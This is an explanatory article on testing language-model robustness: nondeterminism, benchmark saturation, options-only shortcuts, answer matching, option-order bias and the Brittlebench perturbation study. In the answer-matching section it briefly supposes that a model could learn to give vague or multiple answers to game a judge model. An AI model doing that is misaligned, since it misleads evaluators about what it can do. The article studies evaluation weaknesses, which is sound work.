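# Testing the robustness of large language models beyond exam scores: changed inputs, hallucination and distribution shift

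## What an exam score measures and what it leaves out

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write software and hold conversations. Developers and outside testers compare models mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Each question or task is one item, however it is worded. The main result is accuracy, the share of items the model answers correctly, normally from one attempt at one wording. Robustness is how consistently the model keeps behaving correctly despite changes that should not matter to the task, such as a spelling mistake or a rephrased request. A model can have high accuracy and poor robustness, partly because of how models generate text and partly because of how benchmarks count answers.

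### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around it draws one token at random with those weights, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. Engineers call the draw sampling, and they control it with a number, the temperature. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability

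$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the most likely token even more likely. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% at $T = 1$ have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at $T = 0.5$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the likelier one approaches 100%. "Temperature 0" means skipping the random draw and taking the top token. Chatbots normally sample, so they can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

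Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output repeatable, the same prompt can produce different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open Qwen model at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

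The cause is the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and it changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they calculate, a different order can change the last digits of the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

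Differences between runs are harmless when a model only phrases a birthplace in two ways, but they can also change test scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites earlier work in which repeated runs at fixed settings shifted accuracy by a few points. The shift was largest for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so an early difference can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same pattern after changes in batch size and in the number and version of the chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, when sampling is on, rounding differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8, so the variation occurs mostly where the model's prediction was already uncertain. Some users cannot reduce the randomness of sampling.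 According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can fail with an error.

### How a benchmark turns answers into one number

The best-known exam of this kind is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions.

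In the original procedure, the evaluator gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the question with its options, followed by "Answer:". The evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The answer is not sampled at random, and the score does not record the probabilities, so a model that puts 26% on the right letter and a little less on each of the others gets the same credit as a model that puts 99% on it.

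Many evaluators now let the model write out its reasoning and an answer, which a program or a second model then grades. This gives evaluators more decisions to make. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members, lists choices an evaluator must make, including which items to use, how to format the prompt, how to query the model and how to score the output.

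A percentage score is hard to interpret without reference points. Random guessing on MMLU yields 25%. Online workers without special training got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the results of top exam candidates where they existed and educated guesses where they didn't. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, averaged 43.9%, with subject scores ranging from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is close to chance.

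The leading models now match or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, the fifteen best models in early 2026 all scored between 87% and just over 91%. Evaluators call such a test saturated, meaning it no longer separates the strongest models.

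### What the number takes for granted

An invented example shows what a high score can miss. A shopper asks a chatbot, "How long do I have to send back shoes I bought online?" Suppose the law gives 14 days and the model, asked in exactly those words, answers correctly. It can still fail the shopper in three unrelated ways:

- The shopper types "sned back shoes I bougt online", and the answer changes to 30 days.
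- The spelling is perfect and the model answers 14 days, but it adds that the shop must pay the postage under a section of consumer law that does not exist.
- Parliament extended the period to 30 days last month. The model's training data end before that, so it still answers 14.

Training on misspelled questions might fix the model's trouble with typos, but it would not stop the model from inventing a law. A multiple-choice exam written last year would give the model full marks despite these failures, because the questions contain no typos, only the chosen letter is recorded, and the answer key is out of date.

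Treating an exam score as a measure of reliability assumes that the model would score the same if the questions were reworded or the test were repeated, that a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, and that the test resembles the tasks the model will be used for.

A perturbation is a change to the input, such as a typo or a rewording, that leaves the correct answer the same. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), formally describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output $f(x)$ stays "stable or correct" when a perturbation $\delta$ alters the input $x$, or when $x$ comes from a different distribution than the training data. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that gives the same wrong answer, 30 days, to every spelling of the shoe question is stable but useless. A robustness test should therefore measure whether correct behaviour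 survives the change. On MMLU, removing the solved examples from the prompt lowered the largest GPT-3's score from 43.9% to about 37.7% on the same questions, though some of that drop is legitimate because the examples also show the format. For simpler variations in the prompt, Stanford HAI puts the effect at 4 to 5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro. Both figures are large compared with the gaps between today's leading models.

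An exam score also leaves out how harmful a model's errors are. Hallucination is the usual name for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, like the section of law above. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Plain accuracy gives both of them zero. If two models each get 70 out of 100 items right, and the first abstains on the remaining 30 while the second invents answers to them, both score 70%, though a shopper would be much safer with the first. This scoring also rewards guessing, since a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing. Multiple choice also limits the errors a model can make, because a model that picks from printed options can't invent another one.

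A person could tolerate some wrong answers if the model expressed low confidence in them. Accuracy alone doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy there by as much as 24 percentage points.

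The broadest assumption is that the test resembles use. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training or testing and those it receives later. The style of the inputs may change, from edited exam prose to hurried typing or a mixture of languages. The subject matter may change, from school chemistry to one company's returns policy. Prices, laws and office-holders change over time. The users may change too. An exam writer puts every relevant fact into the question, but a worried patient may leave out the decisive one. Kumar and Mishra distinguish shifts in the inputs from shifts in the relation between input and correct output. The new returns law is a shift of the second kind, which is hard to notice because the question looks exactly as it did before.

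An exam score also supports a smaller inference, from the questions on the test to other questions like them. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but might not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider population contains only questions similar to the exam's, and error bars don't show whether the shopper's question is one of them.

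A model can score from memory if test questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. MMLU was exposed to this from the start because its questions came from public web pages. Evaluators can keep items private, as the International Network recommends. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, at first mainly models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Private items do not prevent every shortcut, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the options alone.

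### Several attempts: pass@k and pass^k

A model that answers an item correctly three times in four will usually get the mark on a single attempt, and its score on that item will then be the same as that of a model that is always right. Average scores can also hide differences in consistency. NIST compared two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about the validity of logical arguments. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both, but their answers across repeated attempts at the same question were fairly consistent for the tables and much less so for the arguments.

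Two measures with similar names score repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and suits programming, where a developer can run automatic checks on ten candidate programs and keep whichever works. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed it in *τ-bench* (2024) for work such as customer service, where the model gets one attempt per customer and nobody filters out the failures.

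If a model makes $n$ attempts at an item and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates for that item are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over all items. Suppose the chatbot gets the shoe question four times and answers correctly three times. Four attempts make six possible pairs. Every pair contains at least one correct answer, so pass@2 is 100%. Only three pairs contain two correct answers, so pass^2 is 50%. Accuracy, at 75%, lies between them. With larger $k$ the two measures move further apart, pass@k upwards and pass^k downwards, unless the model always or never succeeds on each item.

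τ-bench shows how far apart they can get. In it a model acts as a service agent with access to a shop's or an airline's database, and a second model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, while its pass^8 was about 25%. Had every task been equally difficult, eight successes in a row would have had a probability of 0.61 to the eighth power, about 2%. The much higher actual figure means that the model handled some tasks dependably and others only now and then.

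Both measures assume independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises counting separate checks on one program as separate attempts at writing it. What the measures capture also depends on what varies between attempts. In τ-bench, the simulated customer phrases the same request differently each time, so pass^k partly reflects the model's sensitivity to wording. Running an identical exam question eight times does not measure that sensitivity.

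### Why exams remain in use

Despite all this, the single-attempt exam has not been replaced, for good reasons. It needs far fewer answers than repeated testing. One pass through MMLU takes 14,079 answers, while five wordings of each item with eight attempts at each wording would take 563,160. Grading is also objective, because checking a letter against a key requires no judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is notoriously hard to grade and they wanted something "simple-to-evaluate". Grading free text requires deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and the best automatic tools for that are language models, which make mistakes of their own.

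Exam scores are comparable across companies and years as long as evaluators use the same items, prompts and settings, but they often don't. In early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network warns that automating grading pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which may not be what they set out to measure. It recommends running several trials per item, checking a sample of automatic grades against human ones, and using automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review.

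## Answering multiple-choice tests without seeing the question

When a shopper asks a chatbot how long they have to return shoes, the chatbot has to produce the answer "14 days" itself. On a multiple-choice exam like MMLU, it would only have to pick "14 days" from a list with three wrong answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that generating an answer and picking one from a list are different abilities, and that multiple-choice scores measure only the picking.

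In their notation, a model $F$ receives a question $Q$ and writes a response $R = F(Q)$, which is right if it belongs to $A_Q$, the set of all correct answers. That set is usually too large to list in advance. If "14 days" is correct, for example, so are "two weeks" and "a fortnight". A multiple-choice exam avoids this problem by giving the model $Q$, one correct answer $a$ and several wrong options, called distractors. The model gets the mark only if it returns $a$. But the input now contains the answer, and anything that distinguishes it from the distractors can give it away. The model can also use the fact that one of the options must be right.

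### Training a model on the options alone

To test how much the options reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the options alone, without the question. Qwen3-4B is a small open model with four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a benchmark had a separate training portion, they trained the model on that. Otherwise they trained it on half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half.

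| Test | Options per question | Blind guessing | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% |

Two of these tests are repaired versions of older ones. The revised TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gives each item one right and one wrong option, because readers could often solve the original items by picking the odd one out. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and higher on GoldenSwag. MMMU-Pro asks about pictures, and the model saw neither the picture nor the question.

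A human reader can spot some of the cues to the correct option. In one biology item from MMLU-Pro, the correct option lists six parts of a cell, while the others list three at most. In a physics item about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine options have the unit J/K and the correct one is just "0". Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, got this item wrong even when given the question. It calculated the change in the gas alone, about 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose the nearest, 3.2.

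Adding machine-written wrong options made the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand each question from four options to ten, which should have made guessing harder. If the trained model can identify some answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its 39% on MMLU implies that it identifies about 19% of the answers, and its 41% on MMLU-Pro implies about 34%. A likely reason is that the correct answer and the new options have different authors, whose phrasing differs in length and style. A model that can rule out the six machine-written options is choosing among four again, and 41% is close to its score on MMLU's four. This is an inference, since the two tests also have different questions, but another result supports it. When Chandak and colleagues used an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written both the questions and all the options, accuracy from the options alone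 rose to 61%.

### Do models use the shortcut?

An options-only classifier proves that a shortcut exists, but not that an ordinary model uses it when the question is also visible, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues cite Balepur and Rudinger (2024), who built a set of 820 two-option questions in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* to test whether models rely on the options when they also have the question. If a model can answer correctly without the shortcut, removing it would not change the model's score.

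Stronger models can do well from the answer options alone, without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three exams, with and without the question shown. All 12 beat chance on the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning texts that three of the models wrote before answering. Some relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered that. These guesses matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

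Reconstructing a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, so a high options-only score doesn't by itself make an exam worthless. But a model's reasoning text is only weak evidence of how it reached its answer, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge after running several checks on such texts. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faulty exam items, reports that models given the full question score much higher on items they can also solve from the options alone. This is indirect evidence of shortcut-taking, but those items may simply be easier.

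Removing the items that one model can answer from the options alone may leave many that another model can still answer that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 items from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, each item's options eight times in shuffled order, without the question, and dropped every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku's options-only accuracy was 20.4%, which is below chance, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 51.5% right without the question. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored well above chance. The exam is public, but Ovcharov found no sign that memorisation explained these two models' success. The better explanation is that the wrong options misstate the law, and a model with enough legal knowledge can identify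 the errors.

Ovcharov also gave the models the question, which helps in judging whether the leak inflates ordinary scores. In a sample of 600 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.5% on the items that Haiku had guessed correctly and 74.0% on the ones it had not. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. Sonnet's gap can be explained in the same two ways as *BenchMarker*'s, and GPT-5.6 was too close to full marks for a gap to show. A different kind of option did prevent the leak. On LEXam, a set of law exams whose options read like "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, the options-only score was at chance.

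### Grading free answers with a second model

Chandak and colleagues propose to remove the options altogether. Their method, answer matching, has four steps:

1. The evaluator keeps only questions that make sense without their options and have a single correct answer. "Which of the following is true?" has to go.
2. The model under test gets the question alone and answers in its own words.
3. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another's output, gets the question, the response and a reference answer, which is the exam's correct option.
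4. The judge model outputs 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 if it does not.

The response must contain everything in the reference answer but may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers must agree to within 1%. The judge model is instructed to assess only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct. Grading "two weeks from delivery" against "14 days" therefore requires only recognizing that the two periods are the same length, while grading it without a reference would require knowledge of consumer law.

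To compare grading methods, one needs a measure of how well each agrees with the true grades, and the plain percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the items and a careless grader marks everything correct. The grader agrees with the truth 70% of the time and has told us nothing. Scott's π removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

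Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of responses that the two graders mark correct. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For the careless grader, $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, so $P_e = 0.745$ and π is about −0.18. If two graders each mark half of the responses correct and agree on 90% of them, π is 0.8.

Chandak and colleagues first used MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check free-form answers to them and so supply the true grades. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems. Its results on a multiple-choice version had an agreement score of only 0.26 with the true grades. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option for a problem it could not solve without the options. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached an agreement score of 0.72 when it graded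 the answers without a reference answer and 0.98 when it had one. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer, so having that answer mattered far more than model size.

Another variant shows that two methods can give similar average accuracy while often disagreeing on which items the model got right. The model judged each option separately as true or false, and an item counted as correct only if every judgment was correct. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreement between the two methods (π) was only 0.43.

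Multiple choice gets a low score of 0.26 because Chandak and colleagues compare it with a different task, not because anyone graded the answer letters wrongly. They acknowledge that it reliably measures how well a model does at multiple choice. The comparison matters to the extent that users need models to produce answers rather than choose from options, and chatbot users need that most of the time.

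Two of the researchers graded responses by hand for questions with answers in words from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both considered suitable. Recent judge models given a reference answer agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. The humans also graded by comparing each response with the reference, so this shows that models can do the matching, but whether a matching response is always correct depends on the reference.

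Later work by other researchers is consistent with this. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), automatic scoring agreed with the majority of human graders on 95.33% of 200 sampled responses. Three judge models, given the reference answer, scored free answers by majority vote. The agreement percentage is not corrected for chance.

### What changes when the options go

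On the GPQA Diamond questions that can be answered without the options, the models that Chandak and colleagues tested scored more than 20 points lower when the options were removed. The best model reached about 60%, so a test that looks nearly saturated as multiple choice can still leave room for improvement.

The ranking of the 17 models also changed when they had to answer freely. Three small commercial chat models, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Several open models moved down, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Only some of these shifts were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that companies tune commercial models for conversation, which would help them answer freely.

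Removing the answer options does not always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on one day's news questions, with and without five answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% or 71% without them, but the ranking stayed exactly the same. Six models have fewer chances to swap places than 17 do, but the result is a reason not to assume that every multiple-choice ranking is wrong.

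For the 17 models, answer matching cost about as much as multiple choice, because shorter responses saved roughly what the judge model cost. Models write longer responses when they are given options, because they tend to solve the problem first and then, if their result is not listed, start again or go through the options one by one.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on a single reference answer. If a question asks for a drug that lowers blood pressure and the reference names one, the judge model will reject a dozen equally good answers unless the test lists them all. Filtering out such questions removed more than half of the material, and law, history and psychology lost far more than the sciences. Translations, summaries, proofs and programs need other forms of grading. A model might also learn to give vague answers, or several at once, to raise the chance that one matches. Chandak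 and colleagues did not test for this, but they suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under the judge model. Answer matching also gives no credit for abstaining.

### The order of the options

A multiple-choice test also has to list its options in some order, which should make no difference to the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the four options in four different orders. It answered A every time and was right once, when "heat" was option A.

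Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that reordering the options could change a model's accuracy substantially. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) gives the gaps they found as about 13% to 75%, while *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) gives them as up to 85%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that order decides the answer when a model is uncertain among its top two or three options. Also in 2023, Zheng and colleagues attributed much of the effect to models assigning extra probability to certain option letters, regardless of the answers beside them. An ordinary MMLU score can hide this bias because the test spreads its correct answers over all four letters, so a model that always answers A still scores about 25%.

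In the newest large comparison, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option of every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D, and measured the gap in scores between the best and worst positions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly and 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. Asking it to think step by step cut the gap to 5.1 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English with or without that request, but 20.8 points in Chinese even with it. Reasoning models were almost unaffected by the correct option's position, though Li and colleagues tested only two, both from DeepSeek.

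*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) also found that shuffling the answer options had little effect on strong reasoning models. On 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.7%. Across the six larger models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For two small models the share was 25 to 30%, with about as many gains as losses. Much of that is probably random variation, since when the small models were given an unchanged question five times, they gave the same answer every time in less than half of cases. Near-perfect scores also leave little room for option order to affect accuracy. According to *Bits or permutations?*, a July 2026 study by Tamba could detect an effect of position only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

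The order of the options still affects answers when the right choice is less clear. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled lists of 20 options, and 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed. When it rearranged only the options that the model gave almost no chance, 15.3% of the answers still changed. A preference for certain letters or positions among the plausible options can't explain this, because those options hadn't moved. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two traits an assistant should improve, a choice with no correct answer. Swapping the order of the traits reversed Claude Sonnet 5's choice in nearly half of the pairs where it had a clear winner, but hardly affected GPT-5.6-Terra.

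In an options-only test, a model's preference for certain answer positions can look like knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of Ovcharov's filtered items and scored 29.2%, above chance, because A was the correct answer in 29% of them. To separate position preference from the effect of content, Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy for each position equals the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position preference, with accuracy ranging from 12.2% when the answer was at A to 65.0% when it was at D. But its four accuracies added up to 143%, so the content also affected its answers. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, and its accuracies added up to 201%. Sonnet picked the first position about as rarely when the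 labels were changed from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters or digits, which suggests that the letters are not the only cause of its preference.

### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

One of the listed options in a multiple-choice exam is normally right, so a model can choose whichever looks least bad. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed that guarantee in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option, for instance "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

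All six models did worse. Of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57 and OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, or from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each answered 18 to 25 fewer questions correctly.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns, because the medical reasoning is the same in both versions. The diagnosis does stay the same, but the task changes somewhat. A candidate can answer the original by finding the best option, but must reject every option in the altered version. Medical questions often ask for the "most appropriate" step, and a second-best treatment may not be plainly wrong. No doctors took the altered exam, so we don't know how many marks people would lose. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's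 drop of 9 points runs from about 3 to 19. None of the six models is current.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, provide a control that the medical study lacks, though only for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. In four benchmarks, they replaced either the correct option or a wrong one with "None of these". On three of the four, replacing the correct option lowered accuracy more than any other change they tried, including typos in the question and distractors such as "All of the above" or "Both A and B". The phrase itself does not explain the drop, because replacing a wrong option with it slightly raised accuracy for most models on the same three benchmarks.

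The exception was MuSR, a benchmark of long stories with few options per question, where both effects reversed. Accuracy rose when "None of these" was right and fell when it was wrong. Kodavali and Singh trace this to a bias towards "None of these" when there are only two or three options, whatever the others are. Small models, at least, seem to respond to the phrase partly by habit, so a drop like the one on MedQA could reflect both such a habit and a real failure to reason. Neither study asked the same questions with no options, which would help to separate the two. If a model answers "reassurance" when given no options but picks a wrong treatment when "reassurance" is missing from the list, its error comes from how it handles the list, not from a lack of medical knowledge.

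## Typos, spacing and rewording: Meta's Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misspellings, stray spacing and rewording change the exam scores of eight models. Its software automatically alters the questions in an existing benchmark and runs the test again. Most of the researchers work at Meta, which makes three of the models.

### Four ways to alter a question

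The perturbations form four groups, according to the part of the prompt they affect:

- Word-level changes misspell words, delete common words such as "of", split or merge words, put spaces around punctuation, or insert runs of spaces into the text.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context supplies a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory version of the question.
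- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary or the sentence structure, or follow no set rule.

Some of the default settings change the text heavily. The typo program misspells about half of the words, so the shopper's question might read "Hwo long do I hvae to sned bakc sheos I bought onlnie?" Another program inserts one to ten spaces after roughly every tenth character, which splits many words.

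Romanou and colleagues applied these changes to six multiple-choice exams: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). They also applied them to two tasks in which the model writes its own answer, HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.

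A misspelling can change what a question asks, so the researchers checked the four changes most likely to destroy meaning: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to examine 100 altered questions for each change on each of the six exams, 2,400 in all. It judged that five had lost information needed for the answer, which gives the headline figure of 99.8% preserved meaning. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as a broken-up "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities. Three annotators rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were in the top two grades.

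The check shows that a careful reader could still work out each question, but not whether people would answer as many correctly while decoding every second word. A human score on the altered exams would make the models' drops in score easier to interpret.

### Separating difficult items from sensitive ones

A model's results on a set of altered exams vary because some items are hard for it in every wording, while it gets others right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation with the law of total variance, a standard result from statistics.

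Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly in wording $j$, and 0 if it does not. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which it gets item $i$ right, and $\bar p$ its accuracy over all items and wordings. The distance of any single result from the overall accuracy has two parts:

$$Y_{ij} - \bar p = (Y_{ij} - p_i) + (p_i - \bar p)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over everything gives the total variance on the left. On the right, the product of the two parts averages to zero, because the deviations from $p_i$ within any one item cancel out. For results that can only be 0 or 1, the variance within an item is $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $n$ items, this leaves

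$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{sensitivity to wording}}$$

The brittleness score is the last term divided by the total. Take a model that answers four items in four wordings each:

| Item | Results in the four wordings | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
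| 1 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 answers are right, so $\bar p$ is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.246. The part due to wording is the average of the last column, 0.109. The other 0.137 comes from item 1 being easy and item 4 being hard in every wording. The brittleness score is 0.109 divided by 0.246, or 0.44. To score several benchmarks together, the researchers sum each part across the benchmarks before dividing.

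Because the score is a share of variance, it can be high even when few answers change. A model that answers ten items in four wordings and makes a single mistake has an accuracy of 97.5% and a brittleness score of 0.77, because the items differ so little in difficulty that most of the variance comes from the wording. The score also depends on which perturbations are used, as harsher ones would raise it for every model.

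### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives each model's average accuracy on the six original exams, with no solved examples in the prompt, and the percentage points it lost under the most damaging perturbation in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
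| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The often-quoted loss of "up to about 21%" is the result for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, after a single change, adding quotation marks at both ends of the prompt. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and slightly helped two of the Llama models. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier for a model than the originals because they tend to use more standard language.

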